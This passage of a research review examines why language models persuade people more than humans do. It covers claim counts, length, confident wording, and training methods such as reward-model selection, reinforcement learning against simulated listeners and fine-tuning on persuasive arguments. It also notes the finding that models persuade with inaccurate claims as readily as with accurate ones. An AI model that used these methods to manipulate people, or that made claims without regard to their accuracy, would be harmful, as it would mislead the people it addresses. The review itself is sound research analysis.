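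| Persuader | Words per message | Messages | Total words | Claims | Claims per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted model | 294 | 6.5 | 1,910 | 37 | 1.9 |
| Slowed model | 55 | 6.4 | 350 | 12 | 3.4 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 4.7 | 280 | 4.6 | 1.7 |

The unrestricted model made hardly more factual claims per word than the debaters did. It made eight times as many in total mainly because it wrote seven times as much.

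Across 13 groups of human and model persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. In an analysis that included both the number of claims and the number of words, claims had the stronger link to persuasion. This suggests that length mattered mostly because it allowed more claims.

But the slowed model doesn't quite fit this explanation. At a constant 0.30 points per claim, the unrestricted model should have beaten the coached debaters by almost 10 points, and it beat them by 4.1. Additional claims must therefore add less and less. Suppose instead that each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount:

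> 4.1 / log₂(37 / 4.6) ≈ 1.4 points per doubling

The slowed model made 12 claims, so its expected lead over the debaters would be

> 1.4 × log₂(12 / 4.6) ≈ 1.9 points

The model had no lead, and 1.9 is just outside the interval. Either the debaters did something useful that isn't captured by counting claims, or the slow, short replies hurt the model's performance in some other way.

Slowing the model lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, out of 100. Ratings of how well the model understood them fell by 6.8 points, and ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by 6.4. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues take the larger drops as a sign that the restriction mainly removed information. But it also removed more than four-fifths of the words, which left much less room for everything else, including stories and moral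 language. The experiment can't separate the effect of losing facts from the effect of losing these other things.

The tie is also weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems. Since the model was told to rely on facts, the experiment doesn't show how persuasive it could have been at human speed with a free choice of techniques. The model also tied with coached champion debaters, and its effect of nearly 10 points was about twice that of the random laypeople in the first experiment. Unless those laypeople wrote much less than the debaters did, length and speed can't explain this difference. Better technique might, but so might clearer writing or a better choice of facts. The comparison with laypeople matters for donation appeals because the human writers in the experiments by Caffier and colleagues were students and members of the public.

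### Confidence and overload

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* suggests instead that models are more persuasive because they express more conviction. In its first experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human persuaders, who earned bonuses for succeeding, tried to steer people towards right or wrong answers in a quiz. People chose Claude's suggested answer 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders.

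Claude used more "maximizers", words such as "completely" and "totally", than the humans did. In an analysis of five features of the text, these words accounted for about 1.4 points of Claude's lead of almost 8 points. Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, while the humans wrote 14. The same analysis attributed 4.8 points to length, but this estimate is so uncertain that the real contribution could be zero.

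The second experiment gave reason to doubt this explanation, because DeepSeek v3 used maximizers even more often than Claude did but had no clear overall lead over people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues later looked for the same pattern in their political conversations and found that models used fewer maximizers than people did. The models also used fewer boosters, such as "deeply", and fewer hedges, such as "maybe". Adjusting for all three did not reduce the models' lead.

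Both results could be right, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and newer models may write differently. Quiz questions also have correct answers, so a confident tone may persuade more there than in an argument about policy. But if models can out-persuade people while sounding less emphatic, conviction can't be the general reason they do so. These analyses only count words, though, so they may miss certainty that is expressed without words like "completely".

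Models may also out-persuade people because their long, fast messages leave no time to think of objections. If so, the models' effect should fade faster than the humans', since opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The share of the effect that remained was at least as large for the models as for the humans, which counts against this explanation.

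The researchers can't say why making more claims persuades people. Each claim may add a little. A long list may be more likely to include an argument that convinces a particular listener. Or listeners may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, in which case quantity would be a kind of rhetorical technique.

### Changing opinions and getting people to act

A charity needs people to give, and agreement alone doesn't pay for a well. In the second experiment of their petition study, in March 2026, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues randomly assigned eight strategies to models that were trying to get people to sign real petitions. Talking to one of these models raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points on average, compared with a neutral chat. The best three strategies and the worst one were:

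| Strategy | Increase in signing |
|---|---|
| Any combination of the other seven | 23.7 points |
| Making a concrete plan to act | 21.2 points |
| Building up commitments step by step | 20.6 points |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 points |

Presenting facts about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing opinions but the least effective for getting signatures. In the first experiment, facts did about as well as a random mixture of other prompts (12 points against 13), so the evidence that they are worse isn't entirely consistent.

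The combined prompt's success is the best experimental support for the hypothesis so far. A model that could choose among techniques did better than one limited to a single technique, as we would expect if a wide repertoire helps. But the gain over the best single strategy was a modest 2.5 points. When the aim was to change political opinions, similar freedom to combine strategies had been less effective than using facts.

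The list of strategies also fits the hypothesis poorly, because it included emotion, identity and anticipated regret but not social proof or storytelling. Only the prompt for facts about the issue explicitly mentioned urgency, asking for an evidence-based case that the cause was important and urgent. That prompt came last, but it was mostly about evidence, so its result is little evidence about deadlines. The experiment also had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether combining techniques explains any lead models have over people.

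Across the eight strategies, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.18. In the first experiment, which compared 15 combinations of model and prompt, it was 0.05. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues see these low correlations as evidence that different mechanisms drive opinions and actions. But with only eight strategies, a standard calculation gives a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 0.8 for the correlation of 0.18, so a strong relationship is still possible.

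Two other results support their interpretation. Strategies that people said taught them more also changed their opinions more (a correlation of 0.85), but did not produce more signatures (−0.16). And opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who did. Supporters already agree, so they may need a prompt to sign rather than more reasons. Most people on a charity's mailing list are presumably supporters already, so results about changing opponents' minds may be a poor guide to fundraising.

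Facts can still help raise money, as they seem to have done when Claude explained what a gift to Save the Children achieves. Facts like these give people a reason to think their own action will make a difference, unlike facts about how bad a problem is.

### What is left in a 36-word post

A 280-character post is too short for anyone to persuade better just by making more claims. At the unrestricted model's rate of 1.9 claims per 100 words, one of GPT-4.5's 36-word posts would contain less than one claim. A writer can fit in more. The invented appeal for a well has about five checkable claims in 42 words, from Amina's age to the day the drilling team leaves. But a person can do this as well as a model can, and the students' posts were slightly longer than GPT-4.5's. Writing speed makes no difference either, because readers see only the finished post.

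What works may also depend on how much attention readers pay. David Rand, one of the researchers behind the experiments with strategy prompts, told Stetson University that facts and evidence are the best way to change attitudes durably when people are paying attention, but that when they aren't, "you need to resort to other methods". His view draws on the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory that distinguishes people who think carefully about a message from those who rely on shortcuts, such as whether the source seems like an expert. Rand was answering a question about jurors and said that his team had not tested this directly. If he is right, techniques such as social proof are most likely to work in short posts that people read quickly, which is close to the setting for which Caffier and colleagues proposed the hypothesis.

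Fluency and word choice, rather than technique, could still explain how persuasive those posts were. Fluency alone may not be enough, since models' paraphrases sounded less persuasive than the originals in tests by Pauli and colleagues. But those originals were already persuasive, and a volunteer's first draft may improve more with editing.

To separate these explanations, researchers could have a model correct and polish human-written posts without adding any new argument, story or fact, then compare donations for the originals, the polished versions and the model's own posts. If the polished posts raised as much as the model's own, techniques would explain little of the model's advantage. If they raised less, the researchers could add one technique at a time to the polished posts.

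### Broad training supplies facts too

According to the hypothesis, broad training gives models more techniques than a person has, but it also gives them more to say about almost any subject. The debaters needed hours of research to prepare for ten policy questions, while models could produce claims about any of 707 issues without preparation. In political conversations, having more facts seems to matter more than having more techniques. Models presumably learn many of these facts from news, reference works and reports, so a model might argue almost as well if its training text contained no fundraising letters.

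In the contests with people, the models' lead was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. We would expect this pattern if the models persuade by supplying new facts, since well-informed people have heard more of them before. However, the difference is only 1.6 points, and knowledgeable people may also hold firmer opinions.

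A large store of facts is not enough. The slowed model had the same training as the unrestricted one, but it lost its lead over the coached debaters when it could no longer deliver as many claims. The claims also don't have to be true. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The ability to produce plausible, specific statements quickly may be what helps a model in these conversations. Predicting text is good practice for that, but post-training can also teach a model to give long, detailed answers, so its habit of arguing with facts need not come from pretraining alone.

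## Which stage of training makes models persuasive?

According to the hypothesis, models' persuasive advantage comes from pretraining. Models with more pretraining persuade better, but experiments haven't shown that persuasive text is the reason. Post-training can also make a large difference, especially when it uses data about which messages persuaded people. No one seems to have run the most direct test, which is to pretrain identical models with and without persuasive text and compare how well they persuade real readers.

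### More pretraining, more persuasion

To find out what pretraining contributes, researchers have to keep post-training the same. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues did this with open models from the Qwen and Llama families, training each on the same 100,000 examples of ordinary conversation. They measured pretraining by compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, which is roughly

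> compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are mostly the model's weights. Each tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points to a model's effect on opinion (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). The smallest model had 0.5 billion parameters and the largest had 405 billion, and their compute differed by a factor of about 5,000. The trend therefore predicts a gap of 1.83 × log₁₀(5,000), or almost 7 points, between them.

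Differences in post-training can't explain this gap, but persuasive text may not explain it either. Most of the extra compute came from making the models bigger. The largest model had 810 times as many parameters as the smallest but was trained on only about six times as much text. All the Llama 3 models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the training data for the largest presumably included much the same appeals and advertisements as the data for the smallest. A bigger model can learn more from the same text, including rarer persuasion techniques, but it can also learn more facts and write more coherently. In this experiment, the larger models' claims were more accurate, which suggests that they had learned more facts.

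In an earlier experiment, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on 25,982 Americans. The models wrote messages of about 200 words on ten policy issues. Such messages resemble donation appeals more than conversations do. Bigger models were more persuasive, but the gains soon levelled off. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was about as persuasive as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the best models at the time.

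The researchers gave each message one point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing the right side. Models that averaged two points or fewer didn't persuade at all. After controlling for this score, model size no longer significantly predicted persuasiveness. Moral language, emotional language and message length didn't significantly predict it either.

Small models may therefore be less persuasive only because they often fail to write a coherent argument for the right side. The researchers warn that their score could be a proxy for something they didn't measure, and they did not label persuasion techniques. Basic competence also can't explain why a good model would beat a competent human writer.

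A model's parameter count predicted its persuasiveness much better than the number of tokens it was pretrained on. This is evidence against the idea that training on more persuasive writing makes a model more persuasive, but it is weak because the total number of tokens doesn't show how many came from such writing.

Neither experiment tested models straight after pretraining, when they don't yet follow instructions reliably. The results show how persuasiveness changes with the scale of pretraining, but not how persuasive a model is after pretraining alone.

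### Two versions of GPT-4o

Companies' own models show a much weaker link between compute and persuasion. For these models, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.32 points per tenfold increase in compute, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. These were the effects of four of them, with rough outside estimates of their compute:

| Model | Pretraining compute (GPT-4o = 1) | Effect on opinion |
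|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 1 | 11.76 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.51 points |
| Grok-3, from xAI | 12 | 9.05 points |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 1 | 8.62 points |

In a direct comparison, the newer GPT-4o beat the older version by 3.5 points, slightly more than the table implies. Judging by the trend among models with identical post-training, a gain that large would take about 80 times as much compute. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap to post-training. But OpenAI doesn't publish its full training methods, so the newer version may also have had some extra pretraining.

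If post-training did cause the gap, it may have done so by changing how the model uses facts. The newer version's lead was largest when the models were prompted to rely on information, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's. Both results are consistent with a stronger tendency to make many specific claims, true or not, and give little evidence of a wider range of rhetorical strategies.

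Differences in post-training don't always affect how persuasive a model is. Before the single-message experiment, its researchers compared four versions of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. They trained three on different public collections of instructions and answers, and Meta trained the fourth with its own much more extensive process. The four versions did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded 2,325 participants. General training in following instructions may be enough for a model to write a competent argument, whichever examples the training uses.

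### Copying successful conversations

Developers can also train a model specifically to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two methods, separately and together, on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

The first was supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their earlier experiments. This raised the effect on opinion by only 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). The p-value implies an interval from about −0.2 to 0.7, so any benefit was probably small. The training also raised the models' share of accurate claims by almost 5 percentage points, so the small gain in persuasion wasn't simply a failure to learn from the examples.

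One likely problem is that a conversation's success depends heavily on the listener. The most successful conversations therefore include many mediocre arguments made to people who were already close to changing their minds, and leave out some excellent arguments made to stubborn people. Even with better data, one round of imitating successful conversations may improve the mix of techniques only slightly, as in the invented fundraising example.

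### Choosing the best of twelve replies

The second method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a listener's opinion would change. At each turn, Llama generated 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased persuasion by 2.32 points on average. The smaller Llama's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

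A simple model shows why choosing can help. Suppose the effects of possible replies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of *ρ* with those effects. If the scores are also normally distributed, choosing the highest-scoring of 12 replies gives

> average gain over a random reply ≈ 1.63 × *ρ* × *σ*

The number 1.63 is the average highest value among 12 random draws from a standard normal distribution. If *σ* is 2 points and *ρ* is only 0.3, the gain is about 1 point per reply. A reward model can therefore help even if its predictions are poor, as long as the replies differ enough.

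The method helped companies' own models less, raising their persuasive effect by an average of 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies may vary less, giving the reward model less to choose from. That would fit evidence that models often give similar answers to the same request.

Choosing among Llama's replies didn't change its weights, so Llama could already write the more persuasive ones, though it didn't reliably produce them on the first try. This supports one part of the hypothesis, that a model can use effective strategies before anyone trains it to persuade. It doesn't show whether Llama learned those strategies from persuasive text in pretraining or from later training on ordinary conversations.

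The reward model tended to choose replies with more facts, but this explains only part of the gain. The method added 1.15 claims per conversation, which would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points at the average of 0.30 points per claim found earlier. The rest of the gain could have come from better techniques, more relevant answers or clearer writing. Labeling the techniques in the chosen and rejected replies would help distinguish these explanations.

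The reward model, a trained version of GPT-4o, was also much larger than the smaller Llama. It may therefore have recognised coherent or relevant replies without learning anything from the data on opinion change. To measure what those data added, researchers could compare the reward model with an ordinary GPT-4o choosing from the same replies.

### Training on persuasive arguments

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of what a model learns from a persuasive corpus. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, first on web pages promoting conspiracy theories and then on claims and supporting arguments from the Anthropic experiment that Carrasco-Farré had reanalysed.

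The last stage was preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Here, each pair contained two arguments for the same claim, and the better argument was the one that had changed a reader's rating more.

The researchers randomly assigned 835 Americans to five groups. Each person read texts on ten issues, such as statehood for Washington, DC, and gave their opinion before and after each text. Except in the control group, the texts were tailored to the reader. These were the average changes on the study's agreement scale:

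| Source of the text | Change in agreement |
|---|---|
| One sentence stating the position (control) | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Llama trained on conspiracy pages | 0.103 |
| The same model after training on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same model after preference optimisation | 0.185 |

Training on persuasive arguments increased the change in agreement by 0.076, or 0.30 standard deviations (*p* = 0.006). The gain seemed largest among people who initially disagreed and close to zero among those who already agreed, though this pattern is less certain. If it is real, the training might help less with appeals to a charity's existing supporters.

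Preference optimisation had no detectable benefit, but the experiment doesn't rule one out. The 95% interval for its effect, calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations, runs from about −0.05 to 0.06. The upper end is not far below the gain from the previous stage. The preference pairs also came from the same arguments as the fine-tuning data, so the model may have had little left to learn from them.

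### Why did fine-tuning work this time?

The gain that Dalmiere and colleagues found seems to conflict with the near-zero effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found from fine-tuning on successful conversations, but the two experiments started from very different models. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned models that could already hold a conversation and follow instructions to persuade. Dalmiere and colleagues compared their persuasion-trained model with one they had just trained on conspiracy pages.

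The conspiracy pages taught the model to write the text of a web page from its title. This may have made it worse at arguing for a particular claim, and training on pairs of claims and arguments would then have restored that ability. This could matter a lot, since models that often went off topic or argued the wrong side in the single-message experiment had no persuasive effect. Checking this explanation would require testing the original model before either stage of training, which the researchers didn't do.

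The training material may also matter. A collection of arguments gives a model direct practice in writing a single persuasive text, which is what participants read. Successful conversations include greetings, questions and answers to particular listeners, so they may contain less that a model can reuse. Both collections included text by more capable models, so copying a better writer could explain some of the gain in the new study, but can't by itself explain why the other study found almost no gain.

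GPT-4's result is another reason for caution. Its texts were no more persuasive than the single sentences shown to the control group, even though the researchers had asked it to be persuasive and given it information about each reader. In the single-message experiment, by contrast, GPT-4 Turbo was among the most persuasive models. The control sentences may partly explain this, because they weren't really neutral. One was "Social media are making people stupid." If such sentences changed readers' answers, the comparison with the control group would understate every model's effect. But this wouldn't explain why GPT-4 also did worse than a small model trained on conspiracy pages.

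Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister the study, which they call an oversight, but they report that they settled on their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. The comparison between the two trained Llama models is more credible than the one with GPT-4, because it doesn't depend on the control text and its p-value stays below 0.05 after a correction for testing three hypotheses.

Supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model to predict the next piece of text, just as pretraining does, so the study is some evidence that a model can become more persuasive by imitating persuasive writing. But a small set of arguments repeated ten times late in training may affect a model very differently from appeals scattered through trillions of tokens.

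### Learning from likes and clicks

Researchers had already tried to add the information about results that most training text lacks. In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh and colleagues started with 180 million tweets from company accounts, then paired tweets from the same account that were posted within 45 days of each other and had similar content but different numbers of likes.

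The researchers then asked models which tweet in each pair had more likes. GPT-4o was right 58% of the time for companies held out for testing, compared with 50% for random guessing. Ten examples in the prompt raised this to 62%. A much smaller model, with 13 billion parameters, reached 77% after training on tweets and their like counts from other companies.

GPT-4o had evidently learned little from pretraining and ordinary post-training about which tweets get more likes. It had presumably been trained on far more marketing text than the smaller model, but with less clear information about how well that text worked. However, a free prize or an attractive picture might earn a tweet many likes without changing anyone's mind.

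The evidence that the smaller model also wrote better tweets is weaker. The main judge was another language model, which Singh and colleagues had trained on the full collection, including the test tweets. Its ratings imply that the smaller model's tweets would beat GPT-4o's about 57% of the time. The judge and the smaller model were trained on much of the same data, so this figure may partly measure how similar the two models are.

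Meta tested a similar idea on real advertisements. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that suggested new wording to advertisers. Both had learned to imitate selected rewrites of advertisements, some by contractors and some by a larger model. One was then trained further with a reward model based on click rates.

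The reward model was trained on pairs of past advertisements that differed only in their text, and it learned to give a higher score to the one with more clicks per view. Reinforcement learning also included a penalty for long answers, because the language model otherwise tended to write too much.

For ten weeks in 2024, nearly 35,000 American advertisers each had access to one of the two versions. The share of views that led to a click was 6.7% higher with the version trained on clicks, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The 95% interval for this relative increase is wide, from roughly 0.6% to 13%.

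This is the best evidence from real behaviour that learning from results can improve on imitation. The pretraining was identical, so it can't explain the difference. Better wording may not explain all of it, because advertisers with the click-trained model also created 18.5% more versions of their text, and Meta's system favours the versions that do best. Having more versions to choose from could raise the click rate even if the versions were no better on average. All the researchers were current or former Meta employees, and clicking on an ad is a much smaller commitment than donating money.

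### Reinforcement learning against simulated listeners

Collecting human reactions is expensive, so some researchers use language models as listeners. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. This model argued for a claim, a larger Llama model gave its position on the claim on a seven-point scale, and the training rewarded shifts toward the claim.

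After three rounds of argument, the average movement rose from 0.21 points before training to 0.38 afterwards. With a Mistral model as the listener, it rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67. The small model had never trained against Mistral, so it had learned more than how to exploit a single listener. But with a Qwen model as the listener, the gain was at most 0.07 points.

The choice of listener made more difference than the training did. Even before training, the small model shifted Mistral's opinions six times as far as Llama's. Forty-five people reviewed conversations and generally found the listener's changes of opinion reasonable, but they did not serve as listeners themselves. The study shows that a small model can learn to persuade other models better, but not whether it also gets better at persuading people.

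### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied the amount of persuasive text in pretraining while keeping everything else the same. Such an experiment would be a data ablation, in which researchers train models in the same way on corpora that differ in one respect. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, used ablations with models of 1.2 billion parameters to decide how to prepare the data, comparing the models on standard tests.

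In their study of registers, Myntti and colleagues came closest to the missing experiment by training one model, with 1.71 billion parameters, only on advertisements and commercial pages, but their tests didn't measure persuasion.

*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) describes models that received further pretraining on Québec French texts, with one genre left out at a time. Without literary texts, the score on a test of regional expressions fell from 33.7% to 28.3%, but the model became better at predicting Québec French overall. Leaving out Wikipedia, which supplied twice as much text, had no effect on the test of expressions. A genre can teach a particular skill that doesn't show up in overall prediction scores, so removing fundraising appeals might make a model less persuasive even if those scores don't get worse.

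To test the hypothesis, researchers could pretrain the same model on three corpora of equal size:

1. A normal mixture that includes persuasive writing.
2. The same mixture with persuasive pages replaced by unrelated, non-persuasive text.
3. The same mixture with persuasive pages replaced by plain rewrites that keep their facts, plus enough neutral text to make up the length.

All three models would then get the same post-training, without examples of persuasion. They would write donation appeals from the same fact sheets, and randomly chosen readers would decide whether to give real money. People who didn't know which model wrote each appeal would label the techniques in it.

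The third corpus would help separate the effect of rhetoric from that of knowledge. If the first model raised more than the other two and used more techniques, that would support the hypothesis. If the first and third did equally well and the second did worse, the facts in persuasive pages would explain the result better than their rhetoric. If all three raised the same amount, persuasive text would seem unnecessary, at least for models of that size.

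Removing persuasive text would be difficult because people often disagree about which pages are persuasive, and a classifier would miss some of them. Novels would still contain stories, and psychology textbooks would still explain social proof. The models would also have to be large enough to write competent appeals. The single-message experiment suggests that about 7 billion parameters could be enough, but pretraining several models of that size is expensive.

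Finding enough readers would be easier. Suppose the true difference between two models is 0.1 standard deviations, about the size of GPT-4.5's lead over human writers in the donation experiments. With one appeal per reader, an 80% chance of detecting it would require

> 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570 readers per model

The calculation assumes that the appeals are representative of each model's writing, so each model should write many of them. Researchers would also need to repeat the pretraining with different random starting weights, because two models trained on the same corpus can differ by chance.

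A version that needs less compute would start with an existing model and give one copy extra pretraining on fundraising appeals and another copy the same amount of neutral text. This would measure the benefit of additional appeals. But if they had no benefit, the reason might be that the original model had already seen enough of them.
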